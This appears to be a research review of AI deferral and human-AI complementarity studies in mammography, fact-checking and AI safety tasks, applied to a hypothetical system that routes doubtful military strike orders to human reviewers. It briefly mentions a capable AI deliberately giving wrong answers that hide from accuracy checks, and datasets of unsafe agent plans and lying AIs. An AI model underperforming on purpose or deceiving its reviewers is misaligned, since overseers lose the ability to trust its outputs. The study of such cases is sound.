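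People can also ignore an AI's advice, a problem that deferral partly avoids. Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026), in *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, modelled people who trust an AI less each time it contradicts them on a case they feel sure about. An AI that specialises in people's weak spots may be less accurate where people are strong. When it contradicts them there, they stop following its advice in the cases where they need it most. The effect on team accuracy comes from a model of behaviour, so its size in practice is uncertain. Under a deferral policy, a commander's distrust could not change the outcome of the orders that the machine handles itself, though it might lead the commander to switch the system off.

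Only 3 of the 106 experiments divided the work between person and AI in advance. Their average effect size (g) was 0.22, but the confidence interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87, which is consistent with anything from a substantial loss to a large gain.

Most of the experiments also used a single measure, such as accuracy. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that a less accurate team may still be preferable if the person prevents rare errors that do great harm. For example, a commander who caused ten false refusals and prevented three unlawful strikes would lower the team's accuracy. With the losses from the barracks example, the refusals would add 30 to the total loss and the prevented strikes would subtract 30, so the total would be unchanged before counting any delay.

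### Practice and feedback

The experiments gave people little chance to learn when they could rely on the AI. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reviewed how the experiments in the same 74 papers worked. Participants typically attended one session, judged about 30 cases without practice, and never found out which of their answers were right. Only 10 of the papers included conditions with this feedback.

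The table gives the average g for teams compared with their better member. Each average has a 95 per cent credible interval, the range that probably contains the true value given the data and the statistical model.

| Experiments | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) |
| Those with AI explanations | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |

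Across all experiments, the evidence that feedback matters is weak. The data are only about 2.4 times as likely if feedback matters as if it doesn't. In experiments with explanations, the ratio is 21. A sensible reason for the difference is that an explanation can make a wrong answer look convincing, and people can learn to discount such explanations only if they find out afterwards that the answer was wrong.

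However, the figure of 0.30 comes from only 24 results, and its interval includes zero. No experiment randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, so the papers that used feedback may have differed in other ways. Berger and colleagues repeated the analysis with each of the original moderators added in turn, and the effect of feedback kept the same direction each time. This makes it less likely that some other difference between the papers explains the effect, but doesn't rule it out.

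Military commanders would rarely receive such feedback on doubtful orders. A commander who approves the strike on the barracks may never learn who was inside, and a court may never rule on the strike. Berger and colleagues warn that late or unreliable feedback can obstruct learning. An army could instead have commanders work alongside the system to judge past cases with settled answers, and tell them after each case whether they and the system were right.

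### Deferral to clinicians

*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) reports the best-known medical test of an actual deferral policy. The system, CoDoC, works with a finished diagnostic AI that it can't alter. CoDoC's only input for each scan is the AI's confidence score. From past cases with confirmed diagnoses, it estimates how often the AI and the clinicians were right at each score, then defers to clinicians at the scores where they did better. This is the Bayes-optimal rule with x reduced to the confidence score, plus a weight that sets how much a missed cancer counts relative to a false alarm.

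Confirmed cancers are scarce in such records, so the raw success rates at each score would vary widely by chance. CoDoC smooths them across neighbouring scores. When there were few past cases, smoothing did better on new scans than searching for the best band of scores to defer, but it did no better when there were many. An army with few confirmed unlawful orders would also be working from few cases.

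The largest test used mammograms from 25,856 British women, of whom 414 had a biopsy-confirmed cancer within 39 months. In Britain two people read each mammogram, and a third may settle the result. The table compares this arrangement with the AI alone and with two settings of CoDoC, which used the AI's result for some mammograms and sent the rest to the usual readers.

| | Cancers detected (%) | Women without cancer correctly cleared (%) |
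|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 64.9 | 93.9 |
| Usual readers | 67.6 | 96.1 |
| CoDoC, set to find more cancers | 71.0 | 95.1 |
| CoDoC, set to reduce false alarms | 68.3 | 96.9 |

When set to produce fewer false alarms, CoDoC did better than either the AI or the readers on both measures and reduced readings per woman from 2.1 to 0.7. The AI alone did worse than the readers on both measures, so the gain came from using it selectively.

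The setting that finds more cancers is harder to judge. Dvijotham and colleagues accepted its lower clearance rate because the drop stayed within a margin of five percentage points. But only about 16 in every 1,000 of these women had cancer, so a one-point drop in the clearance rate and a 3.4-point rise in the detection rate mean about 18 extra false alarms for each extra cancer found. That may be worthwhile in cancer screening. Where unlawful orders are rare, a small rise in the false-alarm rate would likewise produce many false refusals for each unlawful strike prevented.

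An American test used another developer's AI, which detected 86.7 per cent of cancers and cleared 70.0 per cent of healthy women, compared with 96.7 and 84.5 per cent for the radiologists. With CoDoC choosing between the AI and the radiologists, detection stayed at 96.7 per cent, clearance rose to 90.9 per cent, and the radiologists had to read fewer than half the scans. The detection rates are imprecise because the test set contained only about 30 cancers, but the clearance rates are more precise because they are based on thousands of women.

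CoDoC was less successful when the AI was much stronger than the clinicians. The researchers applied it to five commercial systems that screen chest X-rays for tuberculosis, using data from nearly 24,000 patients in Dhaka, Bangladesh. All five systems did better than the radiologists. Deferring some scans to a radiologist still raised the clearance rate for three of them by 1.7 to 5.0 points, without a meaningful loss in detection. For the two strongest systems, deferring did not significantly improve on the AI alone.

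To find out whether a better policy could have helped those two, the researchers trained CoDoC on the test cases themselves and let it defer in up to ten separate bands of scores. Even then it barely improved on the AI. An army could run the same check on its own records before building anything. If a policy trained on the test cases gains nothing on them, a policy trained on other cases with the same information won't either. The check covers only policies based on confidence, so one that also used the age of a database entry might still help.

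Two other findings are encouraging for a system whose reviewers and cases change. CoDoC improved detection, clearance or both for every British reader, including readers whose answers it had not seen in training. It also deferred more scans of women over 70, for whom the AI was less reliable, although it had no information about age. In that group it recovered much of the accuracy the AI had lost but did not beat the readers.

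All these results are retrospective: the researchers took opinions that clinicians had recorded years earlier and calculated what would have happened if CoDoC had chosen between those opinions and the AI's. Google DeepMind (2023), where several of the researchers worked, called the settings "hypothetical". Clinicians in a live system would know that the AI had passed them a scan and would see a different mix of cases, either of which might change their answers. Dvijotham and colleagues call for prospective studies for this reason.

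### A randomised trial of sorting

The MASAI trial in Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women to breast screening with or without AI (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). Without AI, two radiologists read every mammogram. With AI, the software gave each mammogram a risk score and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read the mammograms with low or intermediate scores, and two read those with high scores (*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*).

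Screening with AI detected 80.5 per cent of cancers, compared with 73.8 per cent without it, a statistically significant difference. Specificity, the share of healthy women correctly cleared, was 98.5 per cent in both groups. Radiologists had 44 per cent less reading to do with AI, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*.

The trial's main purpose was to compare rates of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between screenings. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, or 12 per cent lower with AI. But the confidence interval ran from 35 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher, so the difference could be due to chance. The researchers had decided in advance to accept AI-supported screening if they could rule out an increase of more than 20 per cent, and the result just met that standard.

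The detection rate is the share of all known cancers, including interval cancers, that screening found, so it rises when screening finds more cancers even if just as many appear later. The published rates imply that screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it. Most of the improvement in the detection rate therefore came from extra cancers found at screening, and only a little from fewer cancers afterwards. Some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm. However, detection improved for invasive cancers and not for those still confined to the place where they began, which makes it less likely that harmless cancers account for most of the gain.

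MASAI doesn't show whether the team beat both its members, because no group of women had their mammograms read by AI alone. The AI chose how much human attention each mammogram would get but never decided a case, since a radiologist read every one. A military equivalent would send the riskiest strike orders to two legal advisers and the rest to one. The trial's results also don't separate the effect of the sorting from the effect of the marks on the images. Even so, MASAI provides stronger evidence than CoDoC that such a system works in practice, because the radiologists were making real decisions and the women were randomly assigned to screening with or without AI support.

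### Fact-checking with a language model

Language models have improved greatly since the experiments in the meta-analysis, and several newer studies test whether people can still add anything to them. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, an AI checker and people judged whether each of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models was accurate. The AI was right on 87.7 per cent, individual people on 75.1 per cent, and majority votes of about five people on 80.6 per cent. Deferring the AI's least confident cases to those majorities produced the 89.3 per cent described earlier, which beat both the AI and the majorities alone.

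The researchers then tried to raise accuracy on the deferred cases by giving people help from the same AI. They compared nine kinds of help, testing each on different people. The only one that significantly improved accuracy showed people the search results and quotations the AI had found, without its reasoning or verdict. When the AI's verdict was right, this evidence raised people's accuracy from 71.3 to 79.3 per cent. When the verdict was wrong, the evidence did not reduce their accuracy, which was 64.0 per cent with it and 61.5 per cent without it.

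Showing people the AI's reasoning and verdict as well as the evidence raised their accuracy to 86 per cent when the AI was right, but made them significantly less accurate when it was wrong, so the two effects roughly cancelled out. Combining the AI's confident answers with majority votes from people who saw only the evidence gave an accuracy of 91.3 per cent on the whole set.

This is one of the clearest examples of complementarity with a capable AI, but there are two reasons for caution. First, the researchers chose the threshold for deferral using the same sentences on which they reported the result, which tends to inflate it, although a range of other thresholds also beat the AI. Second, the reviewer was a committee, while a barracks system might have only one commander to ask.

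In a later round, showing people the evidence no longer improved their accuracy. People from the same pool had become better at the task by then, and individuals were right on 82.7 per cent of the sentences without help. Deferral was still more accurate than either the person or the AI alone, at 90.3 per cent. Showing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence now made people significantly less accurate overall. A designer who tested the help only once, on beginners, would not have known that it later stopped working.

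### Harder and more varied tasks

The fact-checking result did not carry over well to other tasks. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* covers 1,886 questions on subjects including science, long documents and detecting deception. More than 420 non-experts and GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, answered them. On the 952 questions used to test the teams, majority votes of people were right 49.9 per cent of the time and the AI was right 68.9 per cent of the time. The best deferral policy reached 69.3 per cent, or about four more correct answers than the AI alone. The study was far too small to tell an effect of that size from chance.

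People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9 per cent of questions, so a perfect deferral policy could have reached about 78 per cent accuracy. The policies missed nearly all of this possible gain because they relied on the AI's confidence, which was similar whether the AI was right or wrong. On the questions about deception, the AI's confidence was no better than chance at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones.

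The researchers also tried two kinds of help on the questions where the AI was least confident. In one, people saw the AI's two most likely answers with short explanations. Their accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 per cent, just above the AI's 37.7. But about two-thirds of the gain came on questions the AI had answered correctly, and the improvement on the others was small enough to be due to chance. People were mostly adopting the AI's correct answers, which does not improve on the AI working alone.

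In the other, the AI split each question into smaller ones and gave people those it was unsure about. This worked for questions with separable parts, such as finding several facts in a long text, but failed completely at detecting deception. For a conversation about gardening in which an AI might be hiding something, the model produced questions about gardening and none about whether the AI was behaving suspiciously. The barracks system could fail in the same way if its questions to a legal adviser covered the size of the bomb and the distance to the nearest road, but not who was in the building.

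### Tasks in AI safety

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, looked for tasks where people could contribute more. They collected 3,957 cases, including plans by AI agents that might be dangerous and conversations in which an AI might be lying. Three people judged each case, and their most common answer counted as the human answer. The human answer was right in 62.5 per cent of cases, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was right in 65.3 per cent.

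The people and Sonnet were almost equally accurate but often erred on different cases. Only the people were right in 12.7 per cent of cases, and only Sonnet was right in 15.5 per cent, so always choosing the correct answer when either had it would have given 78.0 per cent accuracy. The figures for Google's Gemini were similar.

No policy consistently came close to that ceiling. Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of dataset, model, confidence measure and type of help, with several deferral policies for each. Even when they picked the policy that did best on the test cases, a selection method that favours deferral, the team was on average 0.3 points less accurate than its better member. In some combinations the team beat both members, but nothing reliably predicted which ones. More elaborate methods, including some that use a smaller model's internal activity to predict its errors,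 also gave inconsistent gains.

Help from the AI again made people's errors more like the AI's. When people could choose among three candidate answers from Sonnet, their overall accuracy hardly changed, at 61.7 per cent. They did better on the cases that Sonnet got right, but on those it got wrong their accuracy fell from 36.7 to 20.6 per cent. When Gemini's help took the form of smaller questions, overall accuracy rose to 64.5 per cent, but accuracy on the cases that Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2 to 21.8 per cent.

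The same happened when people judged detailed plans that were unsafe. They recognised 89.7 per cent of them without help, but only 81.2 or 84.9 per cent with it, depending on the type of help. An army that measured only overall accuracy could conclude that such help was harmless or even useful, even though its reviewers were approving more unlawful orders.

These comparisons are weaker evidence than a randomised trial because Shi and colleagues did not design them to isolate the effect of the AI's help. On some tasks, the AI used for comparison could search the web but the AI that helped people could not, which may explain part of the damage on those tasks. But the pattern matches both earlier studies, in which people corrected the AI less well, or no better, after seeing its answers.

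### When the AI decides who acts

In the maze study by Li and colleagues, described earlier, the AI chose whether to move or let a person move. Three of the four models chose sensibly. The study cannot show whether the teams did better than either member alone, because nobody measured how well people did by themselves, and the three capable models already solved almost every maze without help.

Teams with Command R, the weakest model, did poorly because of its deferral policy. When the person started closer to the target, the team completed 45 per cent of mazes, which was still low, though better than the model's 22 per cent alone. The person needed only five of the ten available moves to reach the target, and probably could have done so in most games with control of every turn. But Command R chose who moved, and it repeatedly took turns itself and made bad moves.

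Whenever a model began a game by giving the person a move, it also recommended a direction, so its apparent deferral was closer to advice. A barracks system that passed an order to the commander marked "recommend approval" would do the same, and the fact-checking results suggest that the recommendation could make the commander less likely to catch the system's mistakes.

### What is left for people to add

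A team can't improve on the machine by more than the machine's error rate, so people have less room to contribute as models improve. On one set of factual questions in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, GPT-5-mini was right 98.3 per cent of the time and people 81.7 per cent. The researchers left those questions out of the team tests because there was so little to gain. Shi and colleagues chose tasks on which a model scored below 70 per cent, and found that only people were right in 12.7 per cent of cases. That figure applies to tasks that were hard for the models of 2026, and newer models may leave fewer such cases.

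The remaining errors also get harder to find. As the gap in accuracy grows, the orders that only the machine would get right increasingly outnumber those that only the commander would get right, until no realistic policy can pick out the few where the commander is needed. The two strongest tuberculosis systems may already be this far ahead of the radiologists in Dhaka.

People still make different errors from machines. On the safety tasks, the error correlation was 0.41 between people and a model, compared with 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini. A policy that picked the correct answer whenever either member of a pair gave it would have been right on 78 to 79 per cent of the test cases for people and one of the models, and on 74.9 per cent for the two models. People would therefore be the more useful second opinion, if a policy could identify when to use it.

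It is less clear that people have a lasting advantage at any particular kind of judgement. The most promising candidate in these studies is detecting deception. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, people noticed attempts at manipulation that the AI missed, while the AI was better at noticing technical threats. But on the one dataset where people scored higher overall, they were right on 50 of 60 cases and the AI on 49.

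*Human-AI Complementarity* gives other reasons to keep people involved even if AI becomes more accurate. People's values change, and an AI can't be sure what they want in a new situation without asking them. A capable AI might also deliberately give wrong answers, which its measured accuracy on past cases would not reveal. These reasons support human control of important decisions even where deferring a case to a person doesn't improve accuracy.

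Most of these studies also gave the person and the AI much the same information, so they mainly compared judgement. They provide little evidence about reviewers who know something the machine does not. The legal adviser with a list of buildings handed over to displaced families would be right about the barracks however good the machine's judgement became, but would lose that advantage once someone gave the machine the list.

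## How being deferred to changes a person's judgement

Researchers usually test a deferral policy by simulation. They collect answers to every case from the machine and a person working separately, then calculate how often the policy would have chosen a correct answer. Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC this way. The method costs little and allows a fair comparison of many policies on the same answers. But it assumes that people judge a deferred case exactly as they would have with no machine involved.

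That assumption is doubtful. A legal adviser who receives the barracks order from the system knows that the system examined it and did not settle it. The adviser might read the file more carefully as a result, or might suppose that the system would have refused the order if anything were seriously wrong. Experiments with real reviewers have found both improvements and declines in judgement.

### Four ways to hand over a photograph

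In simulation, the wildlife-camera policy built by Bondi and colleagues beat both individual people and the model. It deferred only about 1 per cent of the images. These were hard for the model, which was right on 57.7 per cent of them, compared with 97.8 per cent of the rest.

The researchers then asked 198 people to judge 80 of the deferred images, chosen so that the model was right on half of them. Each person saw 20 images with each of four messages. One message disclosed that the model had deferred, one gave the model's prediction ("animal" or "no animal"), one did both and one did neither. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The two approximate figures are calculated from the researchers' published averages.

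| | Prediction hidden | Prediction shown |
|---|---|---|
| Deferral announced | 61.9 | about 59 |
| Deferral not announced | 58.4 | about 56.5 |

Telling people that the model had deferred helped, while showing them its prediction hurt, and both effects were statistically significant. The best message therefore announced the deferral without showing the prediction.

Showing the prediction did harm because a wrong prediction could change a larger share of people's answers than a correct one. With no message, people already agreed with the model on 69.6 per cent of the images it got right, but on only 44.9 per cent of those it got wrong. Showing only the prediction raised people's accuracy by 5.1 percentage points on images the model got right and lowered it by 8.7 points on images it got wrong. People also followed the model more when they were unsure of their own answer, and a deferral policy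 by design selects cases that leave people unsure.

The reason the announcement helped is less clear. Bondi and colleagues suggest that people inferred that the image was difficult and concentrated harder. They didn't record how long people spent on each image, so they could not check this.

The experiment also lacked a group that worked entirely without AI. Everyone had practised with the model, so even the people who saw no message knew they were part of a human-AI team. The announcement also improved the accuracy of two experts on the wildlife images who took the same survey, but the researchers did not expect the exact pattern to hold for other tasks or for people with different levels of expertise.

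### Clinicians who treated fewer patients

A medical experiment found a less welcome change. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025, revised 2026), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues gave 259 American clinicians written cases of patients in hospital with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians decided separately whether to treat each patient for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), since such patients may have any combination of the three, or none.

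Each clinician judged three cases alone and then six with an AI that scored the likelihood of each condition from 0 to 100. A random half of the clinicians saw every score. For the others, the system withheld the scores flagged as likely to do harm and displayed the message "the model defers to you". The researchers used the patients' true diagnoses to flag every wrong prediction, plus a few correct ones to imitate an imperfect policy.

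The table gives the results, in per cent, for the conditions where the AI was mostly wrong. A missed treatment is a false negative, meaning the clinician didn't treat a condition the patient had. An unnecessary treatment is a false positive.

| | Clinician alone | Wrong advice shown | AI says it defers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62 | 50 | 55 |
| Missed treatments | 31 | 41 | 42 |
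| Unnecessary treatments | 40 | 55 | 41 |

Wrong advice made clinicians significantly less accurate, as automation bias would predict. Withholding it recovered part of the loss, and the remaining gap between 55 and 62 per cent was not statistically significant. Unnecessary treatments returned to their original level, but missed treatments stayed significantly higher than when clinicians worked alone. A simulation would have wrongly used the 31 per cent rate for the deferred cases.

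Jabbour and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that clinicians may have taken a missing AI score for a condition as a sign that the patient didn't have it. The researchers had tried to prevent this by making clinicians select a statement that the AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition", but clinicians may have forgotten this partway through a case. The second is availability bias, the tendency to judge things as more likely when they come to mind easily. The AI usually still displayed scores for the patient's other conditions, which may have drawn attention away from the one it had left blank.

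A barracks system could create the same problem if it reported on several legal questions. Suppose it reports that the commander has the authority to give the order and that the bomb is suitable for the target, but defers to the adviser on whether the building is still a barracks. An adviser who takes the missing answer to mean "no problem found" would approve the strike even though the system could not answer that question.

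The rise in missed treatments calls for some caution. All the clinicians judged their three solo cases first, so tiredness or some other change during the survey could have contributed. Clinicians were randomly assigned only to see the wrong advice or to have it withheld, and the two groups missed treatments at almost the same rate. However, tiredness alone would not easily explain why unnecessary treatments stayed level.

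The researchers also chose diagnostic accuracy, not treatment, as their main outcome in advance. Accuracy was 63 per cent when clinicians worked alone, 53 per cent with wrong advice and 62 per cent with deferral. Missed diagnoses rose from 39 per cent alone to 46 per cent with deferral, which was not a significant increase, and false diagnoses fell from 28 to 21 per cent. Clinicians seem to have become less willing to say that a condition was present, rather than worse at recognising it. That would still matter for strike orders, where a miss is worse than a false alarm.

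Experience with AI may reduce the effect. Among the 181 clinicians who had never used an AI tool in their practice, the rate of missed treatments was 13 percentage points higher with deferral than when they worked alone. Among the 78 who had used one, it was only 2 points higher, and their overall accuracy recovered fully. But the researchers did not test this difference for significance, and only 37 of the experienced clinicians were in the group that saw deferrals. The experienced clinicians were also older and more likely to be male and to be physicians, so something other than experience could explain the result. Longer medical training did not seem to reduce the effect, since the rate of missed treatments rose by 11 points among physicians and by 10 among nurse practitioners and physician assistants.

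The clinicians judged written cases, or vignettes, in an online survey that took about 20 minutes, with no patient in front of them and no consequences for a mistake. In a hospital they might check more carefully, or they might be busier and rely on the AI more. They could also learn over several weeks what a deferral means, which they had little chance to do in six cases.

### When the announcement made no difference

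*Human-AI Collaboration* (Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues, 2023) found that people did much better on cases an AI had passed to them. In the experiment, 196 people sorted distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as bears and boats. The AI chose which images to pass on using the separate-models method described earlier.

People who knew the AI had passed them the images were right 84.5 per cent of the time, compared with 83.7 per cent for those who received the same kind of images without knowing where they came from and 67.1 per cent for a control group. The team's accuracy was 80.0 per cent, compared with 75.8 per cent for the AI alone, so it showed complementarity.

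However, the control group judged images drawn at random from the whole test set, while the other two groups judged images that the AI had selected because people were likely to get them right. Most of the 17-point improvement therefore probably came from easier images rather than better judgement. Hemmer and colleagues attribute part of it to greater confidence, since people in both deferral groups felt more capable of doing the task. But they measured confidence after the task, so sorting 20 fairly recognisable images may itself have made people feel more capable.

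Comparing the group that knew about the deferral with the group that did not isolates the effect of being deferred to. The two groups differed by 0.8 percentage points, which was not significant. With about 65 people in each group, the true effect could plausibly be anything from a 3-point loss to a 5-point gain, so the result is compatible with the 3.5-point gain that Bondi and colleagues found.

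The three experiments also deferred very different cases. Hemmer and colleagues gave people images that suited them, so extra effort may have added little. The wildlife images were hard for both people and the model, and the announcement appeared on only some of them, which may have shown people where to concentrate. The clinicians had to interpret a blank space next to other scores, and they could read each blank as a "no". A legal adviser who received a strike order with several checks completed and one question unanswered would face a task most like the clinicians'.

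None of this is a reason to let the reviewer decide who handles each case. Fügener, Grahl and colleagues found in *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration* that people and an AI did better together when the AI chose which cases to pass to people, but not when people chose which cases to pass to the AI. Hemmer and colleagues note that people are generally poor at judging how their own ability compares with an AI's.

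### A run of similar cases

A deferral policy also determines which cases a reviewer sees one after another, and the mix can affect their judgement even if nobody mentions the AI. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) found that three common policies deferred rare kinds of cases unusually often. Classifiers tend to be less confident about kinds of cases that are rare in their training data. On chest X-rays, for example, policies that deferred a tenth of all scans deferred between 38 and 48 per cent of those showing a collapsed lung, which made up only about 3 per cent of the training data.

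Researchers asked 226 people to classify 150 deferred images of galaxies as smooth or not smooth. Some people saw equal numbers of each kind, while others saw nine of one kind for every one of the other. People classified smooth galaxies correctly 79 per cent of the time when those galaxies were rare, 72 per cent when the mix was even, and 62 per cent when nearly all the galaxies were smooth. The pattern was the same for galaxies that were not smooth, so people did worst on whichever kind they saw most.

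This is the reverse of a familiar problem in airport security and breast screening, where people tend to miss things that rarely appear. Pesenti and colleagues think their participants behaved like students who notice that the last six answers in a multiple-choice test were all "B" and start to doubt themselves. In the lopsided groups, the longer people had given the same answer, the more likely they were to be wrong when they switched. Participants also had little reason to expect a lopsided mix, because they had seen equal numbers of example images of each kind before they began and received no feedback.

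If this carries over to orders, an adviser who receives a long run of unlawful ones might begin to approve some of them because so many refusals seem improbable. The effect of a long run of lawful orders is harder to predict, because the galaxy result suggests more false alarms while the experience of baggage screeners suggests more misses. Pesenti and colleagues propose warning reviewers that the mix of cases may be uneven, but they did not test whether a warning helps.

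When an AI defers some cases, that can change how people treat its advice on others. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, had people make personal finance decisions with an AI that either always gave advice or gave none on some decisions, chosen at random. The advice was equally good in both groups. People who considered themselves experts accepted more of it when the AI sometimes withheld advice, while others tended to accept less. A confident senior commander and a newly qualified legal adviser might respond to the same system in opposite ways.

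### The barracks order with a changed reviewer

Small changes in a reviewer's error rate can reverse the decision about the barracks. In the original example, the expected loss was 2.1 for refusing the order and 0.71 + 3m for deferring it, where m is the reviewer's miss rate. If a legal adviser working alone misses 40 per cent of unlawful orders like this one, the expected loss from deferring is 0.71 + 1.20 = 1.91, so the system should defer.

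Now suppose the adviser's miss rate rises to 51 per cent when the order arrives with a notice that the system has deferred, the same 11-point rise as in the clinicians' missed treatments. The expected loss becomes 0.71 + 1.53 = 2.24, so the system should refuse the order instead of deferring. The table shows how the same rise would affect other reviewers.

| Miss rate alone | Expected loss if the rate stays the same | Expected loss if it rises by 11 points | Better choice after the rise |
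|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.31 | 1.64 | Defer |
| 30% | 1.61 | 1.94 | Defer |
| 40% | 1.91 | 2.24 | Refuse |
| 50% | 2.21 | 2.54 | Refuse (as before) |

The rise changes whether a reviewer is worth asking only for those who miss between about 35 and 46 per cent of such orders when working alone. Reviewers who miss fewer are still worth asking despite the rise, and those who miss more were not worth asking even without it.

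The problem would be hard to detect from overall accuracy. The adviser's accuracy on orders like this one would fall from 81 to about 78 per cent, still well above the machine's 70 per cent, so an army that looked only at accuracy would go on deferring.

The notice could also make an adviser more careful, as it may have done for people looking at wildlife photographs. If the adviser's miss rate fell from 48 to 44 per cent, the expected loss of deferring would drop from 2.15 to 2.03, and an adviser whom the simulation had ruled out would become worth asking.

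Nobody has shown that the clinicians' shift occurs in legal review. A lawyer may take a deferral as a warning instead of a reassurance, especially if lawyers are rewarded for finding problems. The 11-point figure shows how large such an effect can be in one group of trained professionals, but it should not be used as an estimate in a military cost calculation.

### Measuring reviewers inside the workflow

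An army could measure how its own reviewers respond to deferral by running an exercise with past orders whose lawfulness is settled. A random half of the reviewers would see each order with the system's deferral notice, and the other half would see the same order with no sign that a machine was involved. Random assignment from the start would avoid the sequence problem in the clinicians' survey. The exercise should use the same screens and mix of orders as the real system, and it should count misses and false alarms separately.

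To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in the miss rate from 40 to 51 per cent, such a test would need about 320 judgements of unlawful orders with the notice and another 320 without it. Thirty-two reviewers in each group could provide these by judging ten unlawful orders each, but answers from the same person tend to be similar, so the test would need somewhat more judgements than this. A smaller test could still detect a very large change or show which wording of the notice confuses people.

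Airports already test their security screeners during real work. Their X-ray machines insert stored pictures of weapons and other prohibited items into the images of passengers' bags, then record whether the screener notices. This also gives screeners regular feedback, which real threats are too rare to provide. But the inserted pictures vary in difficulty and don't always look realistic, so the results may not show how well a screener would find a real weapon. Invented strike orders would have the same weakness and would be far more dangerous to mix with real ones, so there is good reason to keep them in exercises.

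One measurement will not be enough, because reviewers may learn what a deferral means, as the more experienced clinicians perhaps had, or may get used to the notice and stop noticing it. Retraining the policy on the new error rates also changes which orders it defers, and the new mix may change the error rates again. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026) connects this problem to research on performative prediction, which studies models whose use alters the data they were trained to predict. The army would therefore need to repeat the measurement whenever it retrained the policy or changed the wording of the notice.

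## Limited reviewers, queues and delay

The calculations so far have treated each order separately. A legal adviser could improve the decision on any one of fifty orders, but can't review all fifty before dawn. A policy that makes the right choice about deferring each order on its own can therefore send the adviser far more orders than they have time to review.

### Five orders and time for two

Suppose five doubtful orders arrive together and the adviser has time to review only two. The losses are the same as in the barracks example, and the adviser is the better of the two reviewers in that example, the one who misses 20 per cent of unlawful orders. The gain from deferring an order is the expected loss if the machine takes its best action alone, minus the expected loss if it defers.

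| Order | Chance that it is unlawful | Machine's best action alone | Loss from that action | Loss from deferring | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.12 | Comply | 1.20 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.40 | Refuse | 1.80 | 1.48 | 0.32 |
| C (the barracks) | 0.30 | Refuse | 2.10 | 1.31 | 0.79 |
| D | 0.20 | Comply | 2.00 | 1.14 | 0.86 |
| E | 0.24 | Refuse | 2.28 | 1.21 | 1.07 |

Every gain is positive, so the earlier rule would defer all five orders. If the adviser has time for only two, the system should defer D and E, which have the largest gains, and refuse the barracks order. The total expected loss is then 7.45, compared with 9.38 if the adviser reviews nothing. It would be 8.86 if the adviser reviewed the first two orders, A and B, and 8.27 under Chow's rule, which would defer B and C because the machine is least confident about them.

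The limit has the same effect as putting a price on the adviser's time. If each review cost an extra 0.8, only D and E would be worth deferring. With time for a third order, the price would fall below 0.79 and the adviser would see the barracks order too. Whether a lawyer ever considers the children in the yard therefore depends partly on what else arrives that night. (If some orders take longer to review than others, the system should roughly compare the gain per minute.)

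A designer can't permanently set the penalty for deferring during training, because staffing changes. Alves and colleagues point out that reviewers work different schedules and take days off, so a deferral system has to accept new limits while it is in use. Tuning a penalty in training can also fail. In *Probabilistic Learning to Defer*, Nguyen, Do and Carneiro (2025) tried to make an AI handle 20 per cent of a set of photographs itself by penalising it for handling more or less than that. The AI handled none of the photographs with one weight on the penalty and all of them with a larger weight, and searching between the two weights never produced 20 per cent.

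### Sharing work among several reviewers

Most methods of training with several experts choose the best person for each case, without limiting how many cases that person receives. When each person can take only a limited number of cases, the best person for one case may be more useful on another. Suppose a lawyer and a commander each have time to review one order. On the first order, the gain is 0.9 from asking the lawyer and 0.8 from asking the commander. On the second, it is 0.9 from the lawyer and 0.1 from the commander. A system that handles the orders in turn gives the first to the lawyer and the second to the commander, for a total gain of 1.0. If it assigned both orders together, it would give the first to the commander and the second to the lawyer, for a total gain of 1.7.

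This advantage depends on good estimates of each reviewer's errors. *FiFAR* (Alves, Sampaio and colleagues, 2023) introduced a public dataset of bank account applications with decisions from 50 simulated fraud analysts. Each analyst can handle a set number of applications per batch, and in some scenarios half the analysts are absent. The paper compared three ways of assigning flagged applications: at random, one at a time to the analyst with the lowest predicted loss, and by finding the best assignment for the whole batch.

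Random, one-at-a-time and whole-batch assignment all did better than the machine alone, which had a loss of 918. When the team included every type of analyst, random assignment did best, with losses of 746 to 768, compared with 765 to 790 for the other two. Alves and colleagues suggest that the training data had too few frauds to predict which analysts would miss one. Whole-batch assignment did better when the analysts' errors were easier to predict. In one scenario where the analysts mostly followed the machine's score, its loss was 783, compared with 815 for random assignment and 900 for one-at-a-time assignment.

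Alves and colleagues' later fraud study, which also introduced unequal error costs, used nine simulated analysts, and whole-batch assignment reduced the cost of errors by an average of 8.4 per cent. An army with few confirmed unlawful orders may be closer to the first study. If so, it should check that a clever assignment beats a random one before relying on it.

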